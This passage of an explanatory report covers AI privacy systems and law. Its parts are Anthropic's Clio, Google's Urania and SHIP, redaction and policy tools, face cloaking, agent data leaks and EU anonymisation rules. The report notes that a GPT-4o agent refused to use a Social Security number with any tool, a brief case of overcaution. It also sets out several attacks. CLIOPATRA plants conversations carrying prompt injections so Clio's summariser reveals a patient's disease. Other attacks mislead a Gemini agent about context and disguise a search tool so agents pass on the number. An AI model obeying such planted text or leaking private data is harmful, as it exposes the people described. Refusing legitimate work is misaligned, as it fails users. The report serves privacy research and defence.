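Only the third step enforces a fixed limit, while the others rely on a model to follow instructions or judge correctly. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that no single layer is perfect and that formal guarantees are hard to apply to such detailed descriptions. They argue that several imperfect layers together are enough, and they found no private information in the final summaries when they audited 5,000 real conversations.

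### An attack on Clio

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested that argument against an attacker who tries to defeat all the layers at once. The attacker knows someone's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn which disease that person discussed with the chatbot.

If Clio drops clusters smaller than 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations that mention the known details. These should land in the same cluster as the target's conversation, bringing the cluster up to 50. The planted text also contains hidden instructions (a prompt injection) that tell the model writing the cluster's description to include the disease.

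The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, using 1,000 public conversations and 100 invented patients. Guesses based only on the known details were right 22% of the time. The table shows how well the attack worked with different models running Clio.

| Models running Clio | Right when the attacker always guesses | Confident answer given | Confident answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
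| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% was measured with Qwen, although Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude. The attack also weakens as the dataset grows. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, it exposed 2% of the patients, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. The attacker can still tell which answers are right, so those patients have no protection.

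The most damaging result came in a separate test. The attack produced 163 descriptions that gave away a patient's disease, and the grading model, which is the final check, rejected none of them. It gave the top grade to more than half, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and sex are common information. A stricter prompt might catch these, but the researchers also made a version meant to get past stricter checks, which disguises the description as a harmless request for a paper on covid-19 and the disease.

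### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) reports that Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, analysed about 250,000 conversations for each of three outside research groups. The researchers saw only the resulting descriptions and counts, after staff had checked every description. Anthropic also gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify someone from the results. They identified nobody, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source program.

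That audit tested people who only read the published results, not attackers who plant conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) says planting conversations is possible but far too difficult for the reward, because the attacker wouldn't know a study's dates or question in advance and the planted conversations would have to be selected by random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design beforehand, and that malicious users already create huge numbers of conversations.

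Sampling seems to make this attack harder to carry out against Anthropic. If a study used one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would need to plant about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample. The target's own conversation would have only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being included, and the attacker can't change that, so the attack is a remote danger for most people. But this protection comes from the size of Claude's traffic, and a small company that copied Clio's design and analysed every conversation wouldn't have it.

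Mistakes are also harder to notice when people can't read the conversations. Anthropic warns that a model told to find a problem in every conversation will find one. A model asked about users' attitudes to running might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes exercise. The outside researchers first tested their questions on public conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude data.

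### Summaries with a proof

Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) follows a similar plan but limits mathematically how much any conversation can affect the result. It uses a DP method to choose cluster centres and skips any cluster whose size is too small after noise is added. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. Software adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the summary using only the keywords with the highest noisy counts.

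| Safeguard | Clio | Urania |
|---|---|---|
| Removing private details from a conversation | A model follows instructions | Not needed for the guarantee |
| Dropping small clusters | Fixed minimum, which planted conversations can help to reach | Noisy count |
| What the summary writer sees | A model's answers about individual conversations | Keywords with the highest noisy counts |
| Final privacy check | A model's judgement | Not needed for the guarantee |
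| Limit on the effect of one conversation | None proved | Proved, with a stated ε and δ |

A prompt injection can still make Urania's model choose poor keywords, but it can't pass a patient's words to the step that writes the summary. The total ε is the sum of the ε used for cluster centres, cluster sizes and keyword counts, plus any used to build the keyword list. The proof assumes that Google's software adds the noise correctly, and Google still holds the raw conversations.

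Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. At ε = 25, only 15–51% of the confident answers were right, compared with 100% for Clio in the same test. At ε = 50, 58–100% were right. Both settings give far too little privacy for real use, so the experiment shows little about how Urania would perform at a sensible ε. Kairouz also works at Google and co-wrote the *Urania* paper, though the attack on Clio doesn't depend on that.

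Urania's summaries lose detail in exchange for a provable privacy guarantee. Liu and colleagues found that they covered 91% of the topics found by a simplified Clio when no noise was added, 72% at the weakest privacy setting and 8% at the strongest, where the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. They call the strongest setting "high privacy", but its total privacy budget is ε = 5. An LLM judge preferred Urania's summaries 62–70% of the time, but gave both systems average scores below 1.4 out of 5.

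*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), another Google system, combines summaries with synthetic data. An analyst lists questions in advance, and a model sorts each conversation into categories relevant to those questions, such as topic and type of request. SHIP then releases a synthetic table with a DP guarantee. The researchers gave an AI agent each system's output and tested the agent on factual questions about WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

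| System | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urania | 6% | 7% | 7% |
| Flat-Open, an earlier method based on categories | 45% | 46% | 45% |
| SHIP | 63% | 53% | 59% |

The comparison favours SHIP because it is designed for listed questions, while Urania is meant for open-ended exploration. The answer key also used three levels of categories, as SHIP does. Weakening the privacy protection did not clearly improve any of the systems, so noise was probably not the main obstacle. SHIP did badly on questions about the order of topics in long conversations, because few people follow exactly the same sequence.

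### Urania in use

In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (November 2026), Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people made or edited images. The results included about 800 clusters, with titles such as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores", and nobody at Google had to look at the pictures or prompts. Together, the published statistics have ε ≤ 0.04, so an attacker who was 50% sure that a given conversation was included could become at most 51% sure by seeing them. This guarantee is much stronger than any in the *Urania* experiments, probably in part because random sampling leaves most conversations out of the analysis.

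As with VaultGemma, a detail that occurs in thousands of conversations can still appear in a summary, so the researchers overstate the protection when they write that summaries won't contain personal details even if the keywords do.

The privacy guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person, so someone who edited family photographs in 100 conversations has much weaker protection, with a total ε of up to 4. Google could avoid this by using only one conversation from each person, but it would then have less data and undercount its heaviest users.

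## Can AI tools help people protect their own privacy?

Companies run most of the systems described so far, so people have to trust them to choose a protection and apply it properly. AI tools can also help individuals directly with small tasks before they share data, such as understanding a privacy policy or removing a name from a chatbot prompt. These tools do less to protect data that is already public, and altering photographs to fool face recognition has failed. AI agents could take over more of the work, but an agent has to see someone's private data before it can manage their privacy.

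### Explaining privacy policies

*Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) describes PRISMe, a browser extension that evaluates privacy policies for users. All 22 participants in the paper's study said that they rarely or never read these policies. PRISMe fetches a website's policy and uses GPT-4o to choose criteria that suit the type of site and score the policy on each. A green, yellow or red smiley shows the average score, and users can click through to the reasons or ask questions in a chat.

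Participants gave PRISMe 88.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where 68 to 70 is typical. That score measures whether they liked the tool, so the researchers also checked all 368 chat answers for mistakes. One answer included the claim that outside auditors checked PayPal's anonymisation, which wasn't in the policy. Another repeated TikTok's reassuring phrase "trusted partners". The researchers then changed the chat to base its answers on passages retrieved from the policy, and replayed the questions.

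| Problem | Original chat, 368 answers | With retrieved passages, 196 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Left out relevant information | 12 | 5 |
| Copied the company's flattering language | 12 | 0 |
| Too general to be useful | 8 | 2 |
| Invented information | 5 | 0 |
| Misunderstood the question | 4 | 0 |
| Seemed to contradict itself | 2 | 2 |

The new version made fewer mistakes partly because it declined to answer another 143 questions. Declining was usually correct because the policy was vague or didn't address the question, but in 43 cases the system missed the relevant passage or couldn't combine several passages.

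*Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026) reports that people who used a similar tool understood policies better than people without help. It's less clear whether better understanding changes what people do. In one PRISMe task, participants chose between four online bookshops that charged the same price, so the study can't show whether anyone would pay more for privacy.

### Warnings before posting

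A policy assistant helps someone decide whether to trust a company, and other tools check what the person is about to reveal. In *Measuring, Modeling, and Helping People Account for Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures* (Krsek, Kabra and colleagues, 2024), 21 Reddit users each ran two of their own posts through a model that highlights revealing phrases and labels them with one of 19 categories, such as age or health.

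Participants agreed with 58% of the tool's highlights, and 82% of them wanted to keep using the tool or would recommend it. But they changed only 15% of the highlighted phrases. They mostly kept phrases they considered essential to the post and changed those that seemed especially risky. That may be a good result, because someone asking for advice about an illness has to mention the illness. But it makes a detector's accuracy a poor measure of how much protection people get from it. The model also ignored context. For instance, it flagged a city's name in a post to that city's forum.

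A highlight doesn't show how big the risk is. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, Krsek, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that would estimate how many people match a description. "A woman in the US" fits about 170 million people, and adding that she plays tennis cuts this to about 11 million. Adding her age, state and usual tennis court might leave only a handful.

The researchers showed 44 Reddit users unfinished comic strips about such a tool and asked them to write what happened next. In 79 of the 132 endings, the character edited the post and avoided identification. In others, the number caused anxiety or made the character hold back more than necessary. The endings are guesses about fictional people, so they are useful for designing a tool but weak evidence that one would work.

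### Taking details out of chatbot prompts

Rescriber, the browser extension that offers to remove personal details from chatbot messages, leaves the choice to the user in a similar way. *Rescriber* (2024) describes how it works:

1. When the user stops typing, an LLM highlights names, places, dates, health details and other personal information.
2. The user picks which details to replace with a placeholder, such as NAME1, and which to make vaguer, such as "young adults" for "20 years old".
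3. The chatbot receives only the edited message.
4. The extension puts the original details back into the chatbot's reply, using a list stored on the user's computer.

In the paper's example, a student in South Korea asks how to handle a party where people will be drinking, because her friend Jennie is allergic to alcohol. She hides Jennie's name and both their ages but keeps the country and the allergy, which an automatic filter might also have deleted, because the advice depends on them.

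The researchers compared a small model that can run on a laptop with GPT-4o, which runs on OpenAI's servers. The first two columns come from 240 test messages, and the last column comes from a study with 12 users.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Details removed or made vaguer per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, on the user's computer | 94% | 63% | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o, through OpenAI | 94% | 88% | 8.0 |
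| Presidio, for comparison | 69% | 68% | not tested |

The GPT-4o version is useful only for comparison, because it sends the unedited message to OpenAI. The local model missed more than a third of the details, yet the 12 users rated the two versions about equally at reducing disclosure and easing their worries. With so few users, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in opinion, but the result isn't surprising, because users can see what a tool highlights more easily than what it misses. Newer small models would probably find more of the details.

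Redaction rarely spoiled the chatbot's answers, except when users asked it to analyse a table full of placeholders.

How much redaction someone needs also depends on the task. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) compares a runner who wants a rough training plan with an employee who summarises confidential reports. The runner can tolerate mistakes in the plan and mainly wants to avoid targeted advertising. The employee needs strong protection and an accurate summary. Ganesh and colleagues examined 11 publicly available tools for protecting prompts, and all of them came with a promise to cover general chatbot use. They argue that such promises give people a false sense of security, and Rescriber's ratings suggest that this concern is justified.

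### Why altered photographs stopped working

People can delete their names from a prompt, but those who post photographs usually want their friends to recognise them, so they can't delete the face. Image cloaking makes slight changes to the pixels that are meant to stop software from recognising the face while leaving it looking the same to people. The best-known tool is Fawkes, which an academic team released in 2020. It had more than 500,000 downloads by April 2021.

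A face recogniser converts each photograph into a list of numbers, and similar faces get similar numbers. To identify someone in a new photograph, it finds the closest stored match and returns that person's name. Suppose it used only two numbers, with Ana's face at (2, 3) and a stranger, Bea, at (3, 4). Ana cloaks all her photographs before posting them, and a company that copies them stores her at (8, 7). A shop camera later films her real face, at (2, 3). That is 7.2 from her own entry and 1.4 from Bea's, so the system identifies her as Bea.

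*Fawkes* (2020) reported that this worked every time against commercial face recognition from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. *LowKey* (2021), which introduced a rival tool, objected that those tests used a collection of only 50 images and that the changes were often visible.

The bigger weakness is that Fawkes has to alter a photograph without information about which recogniser will process it. It calculates its changes using recognisers its designers already have, and relies on those changes working against others too. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated two ways to defeat both Fawkes and LowKey.

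The first is to train a recogniser against them. Anyone can run the cloaking tools on photographs of celebrities, then train a recogniser to give the original and cloaked versions similar numbers. After this training, cloaking gave no protection against the researchers' recogniser, which had previously misidentified people who cloaked their photographs 55–77% of the time and everyone else 8% of the time.

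The second way to defeat these tools is to wait for a recogniser they can't fool. In April 2021, Fawkes's designers updated it to target a newer recogniser. The update fooled that recogniser every time but failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace, but not a recogniser that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built from CLIP, an OpenAI image model released in the same month as LowKey.

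Once the company has copied Ana's photographs, she can't change those copies, and it can run a better recogniser on them at any time. A person can still recognise her in them, so they contain the information that better software would need. Updating her cloaking tool doesn't help much. When half of a user's photographs were cloaked with the old version of Fawkes and half with the new one, the recogniser that the update was meant to defeat was wrong only 6% of the time. One uncloaked photograph can also undo most of the protection, and many people had posted dozens before Fawkes existed.

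These tests used tidy photographs of 530 celebrities, with one person cloaking at a time, which may have made recognition easier than it would be in practice. Even with a better test set, a cloaked photograph would still have to fool every recogniser anyone builds while the person's face stays much the same. Cloaking may even do harm. Some people may post photographs they would otherwise have kept private, and police could use software to spot who is cloaking. The researchers' detector did this with 99.8% precision and recall.

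Makeup or patterned glasses worn in front of a camera are more likely to work, because the wearer can adapt to a facial recognition system that is already in use. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legislation to protect them against the copying of their online photographs.

### Cleaning up afterwards

People seem to want more help with information they have already shared than with what they are about to share. In *From Fragmentation to Integration*, Xu and Li (2026) interviewed 12 people about managing their privacy across many apps. One woman realised that someone she met on a dating app could find her through Strava, an exercise app that shows her real name. Xu and Li then drew up nine ideas for AI agents and had 116 Americans rate and rank some of them.

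Participants' three favourite agents all dealt with old data. One would find what is publicly visible about a person and suggest how to make their accounts harder to link. Another would review old posts as the person's preferences changed, and the third would delete their history at set intervals. Some participants expected an agent to be more accurate than they were, but they had seen only illustrated stories, and no working agent existed to test that belief. Others worried that a hacker who broke into the agent would get everything at once.

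Deletion requests seem ideal for such an agent. Data brokers sell information about people who never gave it to them directly, and removing it used to require finding a separate form for each company. *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026) notes that reporters found 35 brokers whose deletion pages contained code to keep the pages out of Google's search results.

In January 2026, California made much of that work unnecessary for its residents with its free Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which sends one request to every registered broker. CalPrivacy, the state agency that runs DROP, says in *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) that a request takes less than ten minutes and reaches over 600 brokers. JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live* lists the brokers' duties, which began on August 1. Brokers must collect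 new requests at least every 45 days, act on them within 90 days, and keep a list of people whose data they may not gather or sell again. If a broker can't resolve a deletion request, it must at least stop selling the person's data.

An agent could still look up optional details that help brokers find the right records, such as a phone's advertising ID or a car's identification number, but the user would have to hand over more personal data to get data deleted. It could also write to companies that DROP doesn't cover, such as shops and apps that people dealt with directly, or help people who live outside California. Brokers are allowed to keep information that the government makes public, so an agent couldn't force them to delete it.

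It is too early to say how well brokers comply. Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* reports that CalPrivacy planned to review their first 90 days. Journalists at The Markup also recruited readers to test the system, in *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026).

### When an agent tells the wrong person

An agent that cleans up old posts needs access to the user's accounts, and one that handles e-mail can read all of it. *Agents That Know Too Much* points out that agents often have broader permissions than any single task requires, and that information an agent stores in one session can appear in another, even with a different user.

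Such an agent has to share information to be useful, so contextual integrity is a better standard for judging it than secrecy. This theory, from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that privacy means information flowing in ways that are appropriate to its setting. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on what the information is, whom it concerns, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. Suppose Ana's agent arranges an operation for her. It should tell the surgeon her diagnosis and tell her manager the dates she will be away. Telling the manager the diagnosis would violate her privacy, even though she gave the agent the information and asked it to write the message.

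AI agents have often revealed private information while carrying out tasks. In *PrivacyLens* (2024), Yijia Shao and colleagues gave language models tasks such as writing an e-mail, along with private information that the models should have left out. GPT-4 leaked some of that information in 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. The models did much better when asked directly whether a disclosure was acceptable, which suggests that they could recognize the privacy norm but didn't reliably apply it during a task.

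An outsider can also lie about the context to get an AI agent to disclose personal data. Eugene Bagdasarian and colleagues tested this in 2024 on an agent based on Google's Gemini Ultra. The agent protected 94% of the data it should have withheld, but only 45% after a single message designed to make disclosure seem appropriate. Their defence, AirGapAgent, selects the data the task requires before the agent talks to anyone else, so the agent has little else to disclose. With this defence, 97% of the data was protected against the same attack.

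Today's models may do better on both tests, but the tests measure only part of the risk. *Agents That Know Too Much* found no benchmark that follows an agent through databases, files, memory and messages under a single privacy policy. The survey's main recommendation for developers is information-flow control, which attaches a label to each piece of data. A label such as "doctors only" stays with Ana's diagnosis when the agent summarises it or combines it with other data. Software then blocks any message that would break the rules, though someone still has to write them.

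### Checking an agent against a privacy policy

One possible source of rules is the company's own privacy policy. Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025), in *AUDAGENT*, built a tool that checks an agent against it while the agent works:

1. Four LLMs read the policy and list what data the company collects, why, who receives it and how long the company keeps it. The tool retains the types of data that at least three of them found.
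2. Presidio looks for personal details in the traffic between the agent, its language model and outside services.
3. The tool compares each detail with the policy and with any rules the user has added. It shows violations in red and can block them.

In a demonstration, a user asked an agent to look up a friend, Bob, and complete his contact details. The agent tried to send Bob's e-mail address to a search service. The company's policy allowed the agent to process Bob's data, and AudAgent flagged the search only because the user had added a rule against sharing that address. An agent can therefore obey a company's policy and still share something its user wouldn't want shared. AudAgent also reduces every purpose in a policy to "relevant" or "irrelevant", which loses much of what contextual integrity depends on.

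Zheng and colleagues also tested, without AudAgent's protection, how four agents handled US Social Security numbers. All four refused to search the web for the user's number. The researchers then disguised the search tool as one that saves files and asked the agents to save the number. The agents based on Claude and Gemini complied, the DeepSeek agent warned the user and asked for confirmation, and the GPT-4o agent refused. This tests whether a tool can deceive an agent as much as it tests the agent's judgement. The GPT-4o agent refused to use the number with any tool, so it would presumably also refuse a reasonable request to save it in a file on the user's own computer.

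AudAgent can block such transfers with a built-in rule if it recognises the number. In tests on two sets of 100 texts, it found 75% of the personal details in one set and 52% in the other. It monitors traffic from the user's side, so it can't detect what a company does with the data after receiving it.

### Who benefits

People who already care about privacy and have suitable equipment are the most likely to benefit. Testers needed a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory to run Rescriber's local model. All 12 people in its main study were worried about sharing personal information with ChatGPT, and 11 had already tried to share less.

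Others may not know they have a choice. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) cites research showing that many users don't know they can stop ChatGPT from training on their conversations, or don't understand how the setting works. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues designed a warning panel that puts a shortcut to that setting next to the message, which seems more helpful than hiding it in a menu. But they tested it on ten computer science students, who probably need less help than most people.

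Ganesh and colleagues recommend teaching people more about privacy and building protection into systems designed for one purpose. For example, an employer that provides a chatbot for confidential reports can choose and check the safeguards once, so employees don't each have to find a browser extension and correct its mistakes.

DROP shows that even a small demand on people's attention can keep most of them from using a privacy tool. It is free and quick and needs no special equipment, yet by July 2026 about 325,000 people had signed up, less than 1% of California's population. An AI agent that filled in the form might raise that number, but people would first have to find, trust and set up the agent.

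## When does the law treat AI-processed data as anonymous?

Most people never use such tools, so their privacy depends largely on what the law requires of organisations that hold their data. Most of those requirements stop applying once the data are anonymous. Masking names with an AI tool isn't necessarily enough to make data anonymous under EU law, because the people described might still be realistically identifiable. Whether they are depends on who holds the data, and can change as AI makes identification easier.

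### Why the label matters

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to have a legal basis for using personal data, tell people what it does with the data, and respect rights such as the right to object. None of these requirements apply to anonymous data, and Krčo and colleagues note that privacy laws in California, Brazil and Singapore make similar exceptions. Pseudonymous data usually remain covered, because someone can still link them to a person. A company therefore gains a lot of freedom if it can call its data anonymous, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, calls the point of removing identifiers "legal rather than technical".

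### The "reasonably likely" test

The GDPR treats data as anonymous if no one can identify a person from it using means "reasonably likely" to be used. Whether means are reasonably likely to be used depends on the cost and time involved, the available technology and technological developments. A remote theoretical possibility of identification doesn't prevent data from being anonymous, but the likelihood of identification has to be insignificant.

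Identifying someone doesn't require a name. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* in July 2026. The guidelines count people as identifiable if someone can distinguish them from others and treat them differently.

Since cost is one of the factors, cheaper identification can change whether the law treats already released data as anonymous. Suppose a hospital released 10,000 masked notes in 2020, when an investigator would have needed ten hours at $50 an hour to research each one. Researching them all would have cost $5 million. Lermen and colleagues' agent cost at most $4 per profile, and at that price the same work would now cost $40,000. Many attempts would fail, but the same notes are much more exposed than they were in 2020.

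Because the test depends on the technology available when someone uses the data, an organisation that still holds those notes may now hold personal data. The hospital can't take back the copies it gave away. The EDPB calls it good practice to reassess anonymised data periodically, but doesn't expect organisations to repeat assessments made under its predecessor's 2014 advice. That seems lenient, since nobody assessing data in 2015 could have considered an LLM with web search.

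The guidelines are still a draft. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October 2026 as the deadline for public comments, and the final version will replace the 2014 advice.

### Anonymous to whom?

The draft follows a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It replaced their names with random codes and sent comments to an outside firm. Only the SRB could link the codes back to the names, as datenschutz-notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains.

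The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people who would receive their comments. A lower court annulled that decision. The Court of Justice overturned the annulment, and Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises its reasons:

- A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it.
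- Pseudonymous data are not always personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone.
- The duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, so the SRB had to judge it from its own position. It could identify the authors, so it had to tell them about the recipient.

The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines personal data in the same words. The ruling therefore guides private companies too.

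The same file can therefore be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EDPB's draft limits how far a company can exploit this. A contractor that analyses customer records on a shop's instructions must treat them as personal data if the shop can identify the customers. An organisation must also consider who else is likely to receive the data. For a press release, that includes investigative journalists, who are better than most people at identifying the person a text describes.

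### Can a trained model be anonymous?

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a response to questions from Ireland's regulator, calls for a case-by-case assessment of whether an AI model is anonymous. Under this approach, developers can't assume that a model holds no personal data just because it contains parameters rather than a list of people. A model built to imitate one person's voice, for example, can't be anonymous.

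Other models are anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about the people in the training data is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators should consider who can use the model, since a model that anyone can download is open to more kinds of attack than one kept inside a company. They should also check how the developer chose and filtered the data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how it tested the result. The Opinion warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks.

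Both conditions apply to "any data subject", so a low average risk isn't enough. VaultGemma's guarantee would be useful evidence, but mainly for people whose details appear in few passages. Ordinary chatbots can also repeat facts about well-known politicians from their training data. On a strict reading, few general-purpose LLMs would qualify as anonymous.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, the original breach may affect whether anyone can lawfully use it. But if the developer can show that the model is anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation. The developer has to document its case for anonymity, and a regulator that can't confirm the claim may find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

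The Opinion is still the Board's main guidance on this question, but it predates *EDPS v SRB* and relies partly on the 2014 criteria that the new guidelines will replace.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a narrower test for personal data to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. According to the text reproduced by the National Law Review, information would not be personal for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. Under a further sentence on later recipients, if a research institute couldn't identify Ana, her record would not become personal data for the institute merely because it might pass the record to an insurer that could.

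The Commission also wanted the power to specify when pseudonymous data stop being personal. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed both ideas. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* quotes their advice that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They also argued that the Commission should not use secondary rules to decide how far the law reaches.

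The Council, which represents national governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data, while Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes a "relative" definition and a new article on pseudonymisation. These accounts can both be right, because the Court already reads the existing definition as relative. According to an earlier Council working paper, the new article would move part of the "reasonably likely" test from the GDPR's introductory passages into its binding text. The EDPB would then issue an opinion on how to apply it.

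When an early draft showed the Council retreating from the Commission's definition, digital rights groups welcomed the change, while supporters of the original plan were disappointed. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that a draft from before October had moved much of the reform into explanatory passages and guidance and that the EDPB had gained influence.

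None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to agree its position in February 2027, after which it has to negotiate with the Council. Rudl also reports that the Council would let companies train AI on personal data without pseudonymising the data, if the companies have a "legitimate interest" and people can object. If that becomes law, AI developers will have less reason to make their training data anonymous.

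### British and American tests

The UK's privacy regulator tests anonymity by imagining a "motivated intruder", a determined, reasonably competent person who starts without inside knowledge and tries to identify someone using the internet, public records and ordinary enquiries. The intruder isn't a hacker or a burglar. Krčo and colleagues report that the regulator's 2025 guidance specifically requires organisations to consider LLMs.

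HIPAA, the US health privacy law, gives hospitals two ways to de-identify patient data. A hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, exact dates and most places smaller than a state, as long as it doesn't know that what remains could identify someone. Or it can have a qualified expert determine that the risk of the expected recipient identifying someone is very small, and document the reasons.

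The fixed list is cheap and predictable. It would probably have prevented Sweeney's identification of Governor Weld, because it removes full birth dates and ZIP codes. But it doesn't name jobs or family events, which LLMs often use to identify people. Its last item covers any other unique characteristic, but someone has to recognise that a detail is unique. An expert who tests for new attacks can take them into account.

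### A hospital shares its notes

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to mask its patient notes, then shares them with a research institute. One masked note reads: "NAME, a teacher from PLACE, has a rare blood disease. Her twins were born on election night." The patient is Ana, and a local newspaper wrote about the twins.

| Test | What it asks | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, for the hospital | Can the hospital still tell whose note it is? | Yes, while it keeps the originals |
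| GDPR, for an independent institute | Could the institute identify Ana by means it is reasonably likely to use? | Depends on its access to other data and on its safeguards |
| GDPR, for a contractor following the hospital's instructions | Can the hospital identify her? | Yes |
| GDPR, if the hospital publishes the note | Could any likely reader identify her, including a journalist? | Probably yes |
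| UK motivated intruder | Could a determined person with an LLM and web search identify her? | Probably yes |
| US fixed list | Has the tool removed every listed item, and does the hospital know of any other way to identify her? | May pass if nobody notices the twins |
| US expert judgement | Is the risk very small for this recipient? | Depends on the expert's tests |

The EDPB's draft also includes a technical check with three criteria: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Roughly, data meet them if no one can separate out one person's record, connect it to other data or deduce something about the person. Data that meet all three are safely anonymous. Detailed notes would probably fail the first, since hardly any two are alike. They could still be anonymous, but the hospital would have to examine whether an isolated note can be traced to Ana.

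The institute's safeguards may matter as much as the masking. If researchers can read the notes only on a closed system, under a contract that forbids identification, an AI agent with web search is no longer a likely means of identifying anyone. The same notes would have no such protection on a public website. But restricting access has limits. In *It's all 'relative'*, Chatzitheodorou (2026) points out that keeping genetic data from a patient's relatives does not prevent someone else from using the relatives' DNA to identify the patient.

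Even if the notes are anonymous for the institute, the hospital still has some duties. Under *EDPS v SRB*, the hospital must tell patients about the institute when it collects their data. Masking the notes is itself a use of personal data, so the hospital needs a legal basis for it.

Notes can also identify people other than the patient. The EDPB raised a similar point in a letter to the European Commission about a plan to make Google's owner, Alphabet, share search data with rival search engines. The Board's chair, Talus (2026), noted that the planned anonymisation covered only the person searching, but the GDPR still protects other people whose data appear in the searches. Talus added that the measures might not be enough to make data anonymous in other settings, so the hospital couldn't simply copy them.

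To support its claim, the hospital should use current models to try to identify patients from the masked notes. The share of names its tool catches would not establish whether the notes are legally anonymous, as RAT-Bench showed.

### The advertising industry's request

On 12 November 2026, IAB Europe, which represents digital advertising companies, published a guide to PETs aimed mainly at regulators. Rijo (2026) reports in *Less permission, more math* that IAB Europe asked regulators to treat PETs as evidence of GDPR compliance, count them as at least a mitigating factor when setting fines, and let them tip the balance when a company relies on legitimate interest. That legal basis allows a company to use personal data without consent if people's rights don't outweigh its interest.

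Little in the first two requests is new. The GDPR already requires regulators to consider a company's technical safeguards when they set a fine. Murphy and Shrishak (2026), in *Protecting the ‘Privacy’ in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, cite several public bodies that encourage PETs, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, which calls them "building blocks" for meeting the duty to design systems with privacy in mind.

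The third request is more contentious. Opinion 28/2024 accepts that extra safeguards can help a company whose interests would otherwise be outweighed, but says they must go beyond what the GDPR already requires. A PET that a company needs for basic compliance therefore shouldn't count as an extra safeguard. The EDPB's draft definition of identifiability is another obstacle. An advertising system that picks out one person's browser to show it a particular ad may be treating that person differently, even if it never learns their name.

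Murphy, a legal scholar, and Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, criticised this approach eight months before the guide appeared. They argue that a relative definition of personal data could encourage companies to use PETs to avoid considering people's rights. Their example is Google's abandoned Topics system, which chose ads based on the subjects people browsed. It relied less on tracking cookies but still observed and predicted what people did.

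Rijo notes that the guide's two live examples of PETs both trace back to Google. The guide's requests have no legal effect unless regulators or lawmakers adopt them. The EDPB adopted its final guidelines on legitimate interest two days before the guide came out.

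## Does the case that AI can undo its own privacy harms hold up?

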